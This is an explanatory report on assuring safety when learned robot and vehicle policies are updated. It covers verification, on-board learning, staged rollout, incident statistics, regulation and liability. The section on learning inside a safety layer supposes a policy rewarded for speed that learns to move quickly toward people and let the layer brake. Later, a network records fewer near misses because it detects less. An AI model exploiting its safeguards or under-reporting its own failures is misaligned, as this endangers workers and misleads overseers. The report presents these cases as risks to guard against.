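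After a small change to the weights, many of the case splits from the old proof are likely to work again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents a program called IVAN that keeps the useful splits, drops the others and then checks the new network completely. The old proof only guides the search, so the result doesn't depend on the update being harmless. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again (geometric mean), and at most 43 times as fast. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the average was 3.8 times. According to the paper, reuse is harder than with ordinary programs because most updates change weights across one or more layers.

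*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions another family of methods, which analyse the difference between two closely related networks. Suppose the manufacturer has proved that version 1 never commands more than 1.2 metres per second near a person. If it can also prove that the two versions' commands never differ by more than 0.2 near a person, version 2 never commands more than 1.4 there and meets the limit of 1.5. This would be a reason to believe the update did no harm, at least in this respect. If the commands could differ by as much as 0.4, version 2 might command up to 1.6, and the old proof would no longer be enough.

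Deployed policies are currently far too large for this kind of proof. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, about 13,000 weights and five input numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Figure's whole-body controller has 10 million weights, roughly 750 times as many, and policies that work from camera images often have billions. A speed-up of 2.4 times turns a 24-hour proof into a 10-hour one, but that doesn't make up for such a large difference in size. Research on reuse is also limited, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), whose own method reuses work when the question changes but the network stays the same.

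There are two obstacles besides size. First, nobody can write down the set of all camera pictures that contain a person, the way an engineer can write down the exact range "distance below 2 metres". Second, a proof about one output doesn't cover what happens over hundreds of steps, when each action changes the next picture. For now, a manufacturer could use these methods on a small learned component with a few measured inputs, such as a network that sets the arm's permitted speed from the scanner's distance reading, but would have to test the large policy that picks the goods.

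## Machines that go on learning while in use

Update C lets each warehouse robot adjust its routes from its own experience. Testers can compare an old version with a new one only if both stay fixed, but under update C the robots' policies keep changing. If twenty robots each learn something every night, the site could run 7,300 different policies in a year.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, whose training ends before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. It concludes that nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, so the safety argument has to cover the learning itself.

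### Weights, settings and memory

A machine's behaviour can change in service in several ways. If a robot retrains its network on board, the weights change, and any of its behaviour may change with them. If it only tunes a few settings, such as its preferred speed in each aisle (between 0.5 and 1.2 metres per second), an engineer can read the current values and knows what they mean.

A robot's behavior can also change while its weights stay fixed, because its memory grows. The action then depends on a third input, a = f(o, m, w), where m is whatever the robot has stored, such as notes, maps or records of earlier jobs. Suppose a robot finds aisle 7 blocked three times and stores the note "aisle 7 is usually blocked, go through the packing area". The policy reads this note with every later order and sends the robot along a route that nobody tested. An inspector who compares the robot's software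 with the approved file will find them identical.

The stored information may not be on the machine. Freyer and colleagues give the example of medical AI agents that search databases such as PubMed, an index of medical research. An edit to the database can change an agent's advice. The researchers note that the proposed reform of EU device law does not address such systems.

Both EU definitions of a substantial modification depend partly on a change's effects, so a change in the robot's memory could count as one. But nothing prompts anyone to check. UN Regulation 156 deals with packages that upgrade a vehicle's software, and the Machinery Regulation's five-year log records uploads, so neither covers a new note in the robot's memory.

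A manufacturer should therefore treat the memory as part of the version. Tests with an empty memory cover only the robot's first day, so testers also need to try full memories and misleading ones. Memory is easier to correct than weights because an engineer can find the note about aisle 7 and delete it.

### How much freedom to give the learning

| Approach | What an assessor can certify | What is lost |
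|---|---|---|
| Robots collect data, and the manufacturer releases frozen versions | Each released version | Fast correction, and usually adaptation to a single site |
| Robots adapt a few settings within verified bounds | All behaviour within the bounds | Improvements that need anything else to change |
| Robots adopt a learned change only if it passes an automatic test | The test and its error rate | Knowing the next version in advance, and good changes that the data can't confirm |
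| Robots learn freely inside a safety layer | The layer's limits | Assurance about everything else, including whether the robot does its job |

Collecting data without learning on board is the easiest of the four approaches to certify, because every release is an ordinary policy update.

### Adapting within verified bounds

The manufacturer has to show that the robot is safe at every combination of settings it might reach. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, too many to test on a robot. Engineers can skip most of these tests if they can show which combination is the worst case. For instance, stopping distance grows with speed and load, so a test at the highest speed with the heaviest load also covers all lower speeds and lighter loads.

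Some settings have no such obvious worst case. An arm, for example, may shake most at a middle setting that matches its natural vibration. A controller can also be stable at every fixed setting but become unstable if it switches quickly between them, so the bounds should limit how fast the settings change as well as how far.

Automated insulin dosing shows that regulators will accept adaptation of this kind. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and their need for it changes with growth, illness and exercise, so a fixed dose soon becomes wrong. In Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and a pump adjusts the flow of insulin. Every midnight, the software recalculates its settings, including the highest flow it may use, from the patient's insulin use over the previous two to six days, but the glucose target stays at 120 milligrams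 per decilitre. If the pump has run at its maximum for four hours, or at its minimum for two and a half, it switches to a fixed flow and prompts the patient to check.

The FDA approved this system in September 2016, after 124 people had used it for three months in a trial without a control group. *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (Bergenstal et al., 2016) reported no severe hypoglycaemia, meaning blood sugar so low that the patient needs help, in 12,389 patient-days. By the rule of three, the rate was below about nine episodes per 100 patient-years, with 95% confidence. The FDA required a further study after approval.

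Beta Bionics' iLet adapts more, starting with only the patient's body weight and learning both the background insulin dose and the doses for meals. The patient chooses among three glucose targets. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), 219 people used the device for 13 weeks and 107 continued their usual care. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% without it. The device also met a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point for time spent at dangerously low glucose. But severe hypoglycaemia occurred at 17.7 episodes per 100 patient-years with the device and 10.8 without it. These rates correspond to roughly ten episodes and three, which are too few to tell whether the device made them more common. The FDA cleared the iLet in May 2023.

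By the end of that trial, each of the 219 participants had a differently tuned controller. The trial tested the rule that tuned the controllers. A manufacturer could assess update C in the same way, by switching on the learning at a random selection of warehouses, under close supervision, and comparing those warehouses with the rest after several weeks. The results would support using the learning rule at similar warehouses without anyone having to examine each robot's routes.

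Insulin-dosing software is an easier case than most robots. It tunes a few quantities that doctors understand, and glucose changes slowly enough for an alarm to be useful, whereas a robot arm can hit someone in half a second. Developers also had a simulator of diabetic patients that the FDA had accepted since 2008 as a substitute for animal trials.

### Testing each learned change automatically

A less restrictive approach lets a machine learn any change but adopt it only if it passes an automatic test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents such a test. The machine logs its actions under the old policy and how each job turned out. Software then uses this log to estimate how well the new policy would have done, without having to run it, and adopts it only if a lower confidence bound on the estimate exceeds a threshold, such as the old policy's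 performance.

The estimate gives more weight to jobs that the new policy would have been more likely to do in the same way:

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Gᵢ, where wᵢ = Π π_new(aₜ | oₜ) ÷ π_old(aₜ | oₜ)

Here n is the number of jobs and Gᵢ is the score of job i. The term π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that a policy chooses action aₜ given observation oₜ, and Π multiplies the ratios across all of a job's steps.

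Suppose a robot chooses between two aisles on each trip, and a trip scores 1 if the goods arrive on time and 0 if they don't.

| | Left aisle | Right aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's choice | 80% | 20% |
| New policy's choice | 40% | 60% |
| Weight of each trip | 0.5 | 3 |
| Trips in the log | 800 | 200 |
| Trips on time | 560 | 180 |

Under the old policy, 74% of trips were on time. The estimate for the new one is (560 × 0.5 + 180 × 3) ÷ 1,000, or 82%. Its standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so the lower 95% bound is about 76.6%. That is above 74%, so the robot adopts the new policy. With 100 trips in the same proportions, the bound would be only about 65% and the robot would keep the old policy. It needs about 460 trips to confirm this 8-point improvement. At 50 trips a day, one robot would collect them in about nine days. Twenty robots could pool their logs and finish in about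 half a day, but they would be testing one policy for the whole site instead of one for each robot.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a variant that takes smaller steps when data are scarce. The software mixes the old and new policies in different proportions, scores each mixture on held-out data, and returns the one with the highest lower bound. With the 100 trips, it would return a mixture of 30% new policy and 70% old. That mixture takes the right aisle on 32% of trips. Its lower bound is still only about 68%, so it would fail a threshold of 74%.

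### Where the automatic test fails

Long tasks are the main difficulty, because the weights multiply. A trip with ten such junctions can have a weight anywhere from 0.001 to 59,049, and a few trips dominate the estimate. The average squared weight doubles with each junction and reaches 1,024 after ten, so the 1,000 logged trips provide about as much information as one trip driven by the new policy. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2019) describes high variance over long tasks as typical, and examines which ways of scoring a task still allow a confident evaluation from the existing data. A policy that moves an arm makes many decisions a second, so this problem arises within moments.

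The log also can't support conclusions about actions the old policy never took. If the old policy always turned left, calculating the weight for turning right would mean dividing by zero. To collect useful data, the robot has to choose some actions at random, which is acceptable when it picks an aisle but not when it decides how closely its arm passes someone's head.

Rare accidents are missing from the log too. If none of the 200 trips down the right aisle ended in a collision, the formula estimates a collision rate of zero there, although the data are also consistent with a rate of 1.5%. The new policy would take that aisle three times as often. A log from a quiet July may also lead to approval of a route that is full of people in December.

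Some methods need less data, but each has a drawback. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proposes learning a model of the machine's surroundings from the log and using it to calculate approximate bounds, which lack an exact guarantee. Another method, explained in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), makes the new policy copy the old one wherever data are too scarce. A robot that had crossed the packing area only three times would keep crossing it as before. This works well with a short list of junctions, but it is harder to apply to camera pictures because a robot almost never sees exactly the same picture twice.

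*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the automatic test for a self-driving system. The system adopts a candidate policy if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, and the adopted policy becomes the baseline for the next round. According to the paper, performance should rise with each round. But the rule doesn't account for error in the current policy's score, and wrong decisions accumulate. If twenty robots each tested one change a night at 95% confidence, and every change was just bad enough that it should be rejected, about one change would pass each night.

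An assessor should also check which confidence level a system actually uses. In the benchmarks of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, some settings for the high-confidence method gave only 10% confidence, or none.

The automatic test therefore suits choices that are frequent, short and harmless when wrong, such as which aisle to take, but it can't show that a learned change is safe for people.

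### Learning freely inside a safety layer

If a verified safety layer stops every dangerous movement, the policy can in principle learn anything. But learning changes how often the robot relies on the layer. A policy rewarded for speed may learn to move quickly towards people and rely on the layer to brake. Suppose the layer misses one dangerous movement in 100,000. If each of the twenty robots makes ten such movements a day, the site can expect a miss about every 500 days, but that becomes one every ten days if they learn to make 500 a day each.

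The manufacturer can reduce this risk by counting each intervention as a failure in the learning score and switching learning off when interventions exceed a set rate. The learning software, like an over-the-air update, must not be able to change the layer's settings.

### What regulators allow

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act permits high-risk systems to keep learning after sale, but the provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence "input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. For example, a network that detects people might keep training on its own labels. If it misses a crouching worker and labels the picture "empty aisle", training on that label makes it more likely to miss the next one. The manufacturer could break this loop by taking the labels from the laser scanner instead. Route learning can have the same problem.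 A robot that avoids aisle 7 cannot detect that the aisle is clear again, so the software should occasionally send a robot down it.

Article 15 does not cap how much bias may remain. Its rules apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028. However, Freyer and colleagues report that the Commission may limit the Act's requirements where device law protects patients equally well, and that it must adopt any such limits by 2 August 2027. For machinery, the Commission has to carry the Act's accuracy rules over into the Machinery Regulation, which already restricts what a machine may learn.

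Aviation authorities are stricter. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, limited its 2024 guidance to models that are "frozen" at approval. The detailed AI specifications it proposed in November 2025 also exclude online learning from their scope, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site for drone pilots. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes the agency as saying online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Manufacturers may retrain a model offline and release it through a controlled change process.

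In a June 2026 consultation notice, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation. A manufacturer can finish reinforcement learning before release, so the extension wouldn't necessarily allow aircraft to learn in flight. The agency is still developing these rules. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they would detect falling performance and changes in the data after deployment.

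In the United States, the FAA has taken a similar position without an outright ban. In its 2024 roadmap, it calls learning systems a research topic and warns that they may adapt in ways that make them less safe. It suggests that they may need new regulations, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification, in which the authority would re-examine the system at intervals. A manufacturer can already train a new frozen version on data from service, but each version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the manufacturer can release one.

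### When a frozen policy meets changed conditions

Freezing a policy lets testers examine the version that will run. It also lets investigators reproduce a robot's behaviour after an accident and correct every other robot with the same fault. If the robots ran twenty different policies, investigators would first have to establish which robots shared the fault.

But even a frozen policy can get worse. Freyer and colleagues point out that changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions gradually make a static model less accurate.

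Suppose new designs replace 3% of the warehouse's familiar packaging each month. The frozen network recognises 95% of goods in familiar packaging and 80% in new packaging. After a year, about 31% of the goods are in new packaging, and the network's overall recognition rate has fallen to 90.4%. A manufacturer with a 2-point margin would reject an update that caused such a loss, but nobody has to approve the same loss when it results from new packaging rather than new software.

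Frequent frozen releases prevent most of this decline. If the manufacturer retrained the network every month, the rate would fall by only about half a point between releases. Learning on the machine is easier to justify when each machine must suit different needs, such as those of an individual diabetic patient, or when conditions change faster than anyone can test a release. Recognising packaging meets neither condition. Route learning may meet both, because every warehouse has its own layout and an aisle can be blocked within minutes. But a robot can handle that by choosing among routes the manufacturer has already tested.

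## Releasing an update, monitoring it and withdrawing it

A new version can pass every test and still have a fault that appears only in real warehouses or on real roads. The manufacturer can limit the harm by releasing each version in steps, so that few machines run a faulty one before someone notices. The length of each step depends on how common the monitored incidents are. With a large fleet, the manufacturer can detect a doubling in minor stalls within an hour, but may need more than a year to detect a doubling in injuries.

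### Releasing in steps

Suppose the warehouse robot's manufacturer has 1,000 robots in service, each working 16 hours a day, and wants to release update A, the retrained object recognition.

The release starts with silent running, which carmakers call shadow mode. The new policy receives the same camera pictures as the old one and calculates its own actions, but the software only records them while the old policy moves the arm. Engineers then study the cases where the two disagree. If each robot makes 1,000 picks a day and the policies disagree on 0.2% of them, a fleet of 1,000 robots produces 2,000 such cases a day, many involving goods that weren't in any test set. Silent running also shows whether the new network runs fast enough on the robot's computer. But running two networks on one computer can slow down the one in control, so the manufacturer has to check for this first.

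Silent running can't show where the new policy's own actions would lead, because each picture still results from the old policy's actions. It also can't show how people would react to the new behaviour, because nobody sees it. For example, workers might start stepping in front of a robot once it begins waiting for them at the end of an aisle. Silent running is almost useless for update B, the faster arm, because the danger lies in how the real arm brakes.

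Next, ten robots run the new version in normal operation. The manufacturer should choose them at random and check that they include every hardware variant. The most cooperative customers tend to have tidy sites, so choosing only them would mainly show how the update performs in tidy conditions. This step reveals failed grasps, blocked aisles and people's first reactions. Workers tend to be careful around a robot that has just changed, so the first fortnight may look safer than the months that follow.

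The manufacturer then widens the release to 100 robots, then 500, then all of them. Some faults appear only when many robots have the update, such as a deadlock in which two updated robots meet in an aisle and each waits for the other to pass. If a randomly chosen share s of the robots has the update, about s² of meetings are between two updated robots, which is 0.01% when 1% of robots have it, 1% when 10% do, and 25% when half do. Updating every robot at one site would reveal the deadlock sooner.

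Before updating the first robot, the manufacturer should write down how many hours each step must last and which results will stop the release. Otherwise a team with a deadline can explain away bad results as they arrive. The old version should stay on every robot, ready to run.

### How long a fault takes to show

Suppose the old version would have caused nine incidents of some kind over a period. Even if the update changes nothing, the actual count will vary. If incidents happen independently, the probability of exactly k incidents is

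P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

where λ is the expected number. The manufacturer decides to stop the release if the count reaches 15. With λ = 9, the chance of 15 or more is about 4%, which is the risk of a false alarm. If the update doubles the rate, λ is 18 and the chance is about 79%, so roughly one doubling in five goes unnoticed. An alarm at 13 would catch 91% of doublings but raise the false-alarm risk to 12%.

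The table shows how long the robots must work before the old version would have caused nine incidents. The rates are invented.

| Incident | Old rate | Robot-hours needed | With 10 robots | With 100 robots | With 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stalls and needs help | 1 per 100 hours | 900 | 6 days | 9 working hours | 54 minutes |
| Scanner stops the arm at the last moment | 1 per 2,000 hours | 18,000 | 16 weeks | 11 days | 1 day |
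| Robot injures someone | 1 per million hours | 9 million | 154 years | 15 years | 19 months |

An update could therefore run on ten robots for six days to check for stalls, then on 100 robots for 11 days to check for last-moment stops, and reach the whole fleet in under three weeks. No practical release schedule can check for a doubling in injuries this way.

The manufacturer shouldn't wait for 15 injuries. A hundred robots work 16,000 hours in ten days, and at the old rate the chance of any injury in that time is only 1.6%, so a single injury at that step is a good reason to stop the release and find out what happened.

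The false-alarm risk is for one measure over one period, and with ten unrelated measures the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 35%. The expected nine can also be wrong if conditions change, as when the Christmas rush brings more goods and more people. Robots still running the old version operate in the same rush, so they give a better baseline than last month's records. This comparison is no longer possible once every robot has the update, which is a reason to leave a few on the old version for some weeks if that version is safe.

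### Near misses

Because injuries are so rare, manufacturers also count near misses, such as last-moment stops and hard braking. The European Commission presented research on two measures for this purpose to the UN drafting group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The research used SHRP2, a collection of recordings of American drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Each measure's score is the probability that it ranks a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

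These results support using near misses as early signs, but they come from human drivers, and an update can change how often a near miss ends in an injury. In the table, the old version has 500 last-moment stops and one injury per million hours. Suppose the new version has 250 such stops, but one in 125 ends in an injury because the robot is moving faster when it brakes. That makes two injuries per million hours, twice as many as before, even though near misses have halved. An update can also increase near misses without increasing injuries, if the new policy reacts faster and passes closer to people without hitting them more often.

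The worst error arises when the learned policy counts its own near misses. A network that fails to detect a crouching worker also fails to record that the machine nearly hit him, so a version that detects less can record fewer near misses. The count should come from something the update doesn't change, such as the laser scanner.

### What manufacturers must report

Under UN Regulation 185, the manufacturer's duties continue after approval. According to Sidley, the draft of the parallel global regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their driving systems, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis. Consumer Reports says the draft includes timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends.

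For someone releasing an update, the most important reports may be those about problems that have not yet hurt anyone. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that would count a decline in the system's driving "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation" as an unreasonable risk. If the cyclist update made the car notice motorcycles later, the company might have to report this before the first collision. But someone has to decide how much variability to expect, and a company that decides after seeing the results can classify almost any decline as expected.

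Industry and consumer groups disagree about the thresholds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that an injury needing "medical attention" could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage, and that a car may need towing merely because a minor bump damaged a sensor. Consumer Reports wants more detail about each event, including whether the system was outside its design conditions and whether a remote assistant was involved, along with the miles driven. The Alliance is probably right that many of these events are trivial individually, but minor events are common enough to reveal a bad update quickly if each report gives the software version and the company also reports the miles driven on that version.

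American rules concentrate on serious crashes. According to a NHTSA filing on OMB.report, a company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and someone died, someone went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car struck a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. This requirement doesn't cover near misses.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a plan for monitoring the systems after sale, and to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, as KAN notes. The Commission's delegated act will set equivalent duties for machinery. For medical devices, which already have their own reporting system, the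 AI Act adds reports only on breaches of fundamental rights.

| Rules | What the manufacturer reports | Latest deadline after it learns of the event |
|---|---|---|
| US order on automated driving | The serious crashes described above | 5 days |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU medical device law | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
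| US medical device law | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |

All these deadlines are long compared with a staged release. In 15 days the warehouse update could go from ten robots to 100 and be close to reaching all 1,000. The manufacturer has to rely on its own limits to stop a bad release, because the authority may not hear of the problem until every robot has the update.

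Authorities also need to warn one another, because the same version may be running in many countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal for automated lane keeping that would require an authority that receives a report of a critical incident to upload it to a shared database within 14 days.

### Who can order a withdrawal

The manufacturer usually withdraws an update on its own initiative, since it sees the data first. EU market surveillance authorities can require a manufacturer to remove a risk, and can order a withdrawal or recall if it doesn't. In the US, NHTSA can order recalls of vehicles, and the FDA can order recalls of medical devices that are reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. A warehouse operator can switch its robots off at any time, but generally can't reinstall an older version of their software without the manufacturer's help.

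An authority's order about a dangerous product normally leaves the manufacturer to choose whether to restore the old version, repair the new one or restrict what the machine does. A US medical device maker that changes a device's software to reduce a health risk generally has to report the change to the FDA within ten working days of starting it.

### Tesla's version 10.3

On 23 October 2021 Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta to owners in an early-access programme. Within hours, drivers reported false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. In recall report 21V-846, Tesla told NHTSA that a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer had made the software miscalculate the speed of other vehicles, so it sometimes reacted to a collision that wasn't going to happen.

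Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. It returned some of the rest to version 10.2 and switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars. Tesla began releasing a corrected version, 10.3.1, the next day. By 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars in the recall had the corrected version. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The release went only to volunteers, and the fault was frequent and obvious to the driver, so a few hours were enough to find it. A fault that made the car fail to detect one cyclist in 10,000 would not have produced so many complaints. The withdrawal left some drivers without emergency braking until the corrected version arrived.

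### When the old version is no longer safe

The old version passed its tests under conditions some of which may have changed since. If a warehouse has moved its shelves and the new version stores maps in a different format, the old version may load an outdated map. If technicians have replaced the cameras, the old version may never have processed images from the new ones. It may also read notes that the new version saved in the robot's memory and interpret them differently.

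Workers also adapt to an update. Suppose the new version stops the robot when anyone is within 2 metres, while the old one stops it only at 1.1 metres. After a month, workers have learned to walk across the robot's path and expect it to wait. If the manufacturer restores the old version overnight, the robot will come almost a metre closer than they expect. The manufacturer should tell them about the change before the robots restart, and perhaps run the robots slowly for the first few days.

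The old version also still has the fault that the update was meant to fix. If the company withdraws the cyclist update because it misses motorcycles, its cars will brake late for cyclists again. A restriction, such as a lower top speed or no automated driving on roads where the fault matters, may be safer than either version. The manufacturer can find out in advance whether it is safe to return to the old version by testing it with current maps and hardware before each release, and again whenever the maps or hardware change.

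### Machines that are moving or offline

A moving car that receives a withdrawal order has to park before it changes its software. If the fault is too dangerous to leave until then, the company can end automated driving remotely. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom calls this "remote termination" in a paper for the UN drafting group and describes it as disabling the automated features until someone rescinds the order. The car then hands over to a driver or brings itself to a stop. Stopping a whole fleet at once can leave hundreds of stationary cars blocking ambulances, so the company might let each car finish its current manoeuvre and leave the road.

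A robot that is offline when an update is withdrawn doesn't receive the order, so it keeps running the faulty version. One remedy is to make its permission to run the policy expire. The robot contacts the manufacturer at the start of each shift, and if it has received no reply for 24 hours, it slows down or stops. A short limit means an ordinary network failure can halt a warehouse, but a long one can leave a robot in a cellar with no signal running a withdrawn policy for weeks. The limit should be shortest just after an update, when a withdrawal is most likely.

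### Liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Under the new directive, an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. Two workers hurt by identical robots running the same update may therefore have different claims if one robot was sold in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

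The new directive expressly treats software as a product. It also limits the old defence that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the matter was within its control. Control includes being able to supply updates, directly or through someone else. The maker of the warehouse robot may therefore be liable for a faulty policy it installs five years after the sale.

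When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must also consider its ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If update C leads a robot to learn a dangerous route, the manufacturer can't escape liability merely because nobody programmed that route.

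The directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to provide updates, and its preamble excludes liability for a missing safety update that the manufacturer supplied but the owner didn't install. A new version doesn't make the earlier one defective just by being better, so a company can release an improvement without conceding that its old software was unsafe.

Release records could decide such cases. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A log showing that stalls exceeded the written limit and the company widened the release anyway would help the claimant. The Alliance fears such exposure in American courts and wants protection for internal safety analyses. Without that protection, engineers may hesitate to write down their doubts. In the EU, though, a company with sparse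 records would also struggle to rebut a claimant's account of what its software did.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. The directive takes the meaning of "substantial" from product safety law where that law sets a threshold, so for robots the Machinery Regulation's condition about new guards applies here too. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which most claims expire. Ordinary retraining that needs no new guard doesn't restart it, even if it changes every weight.
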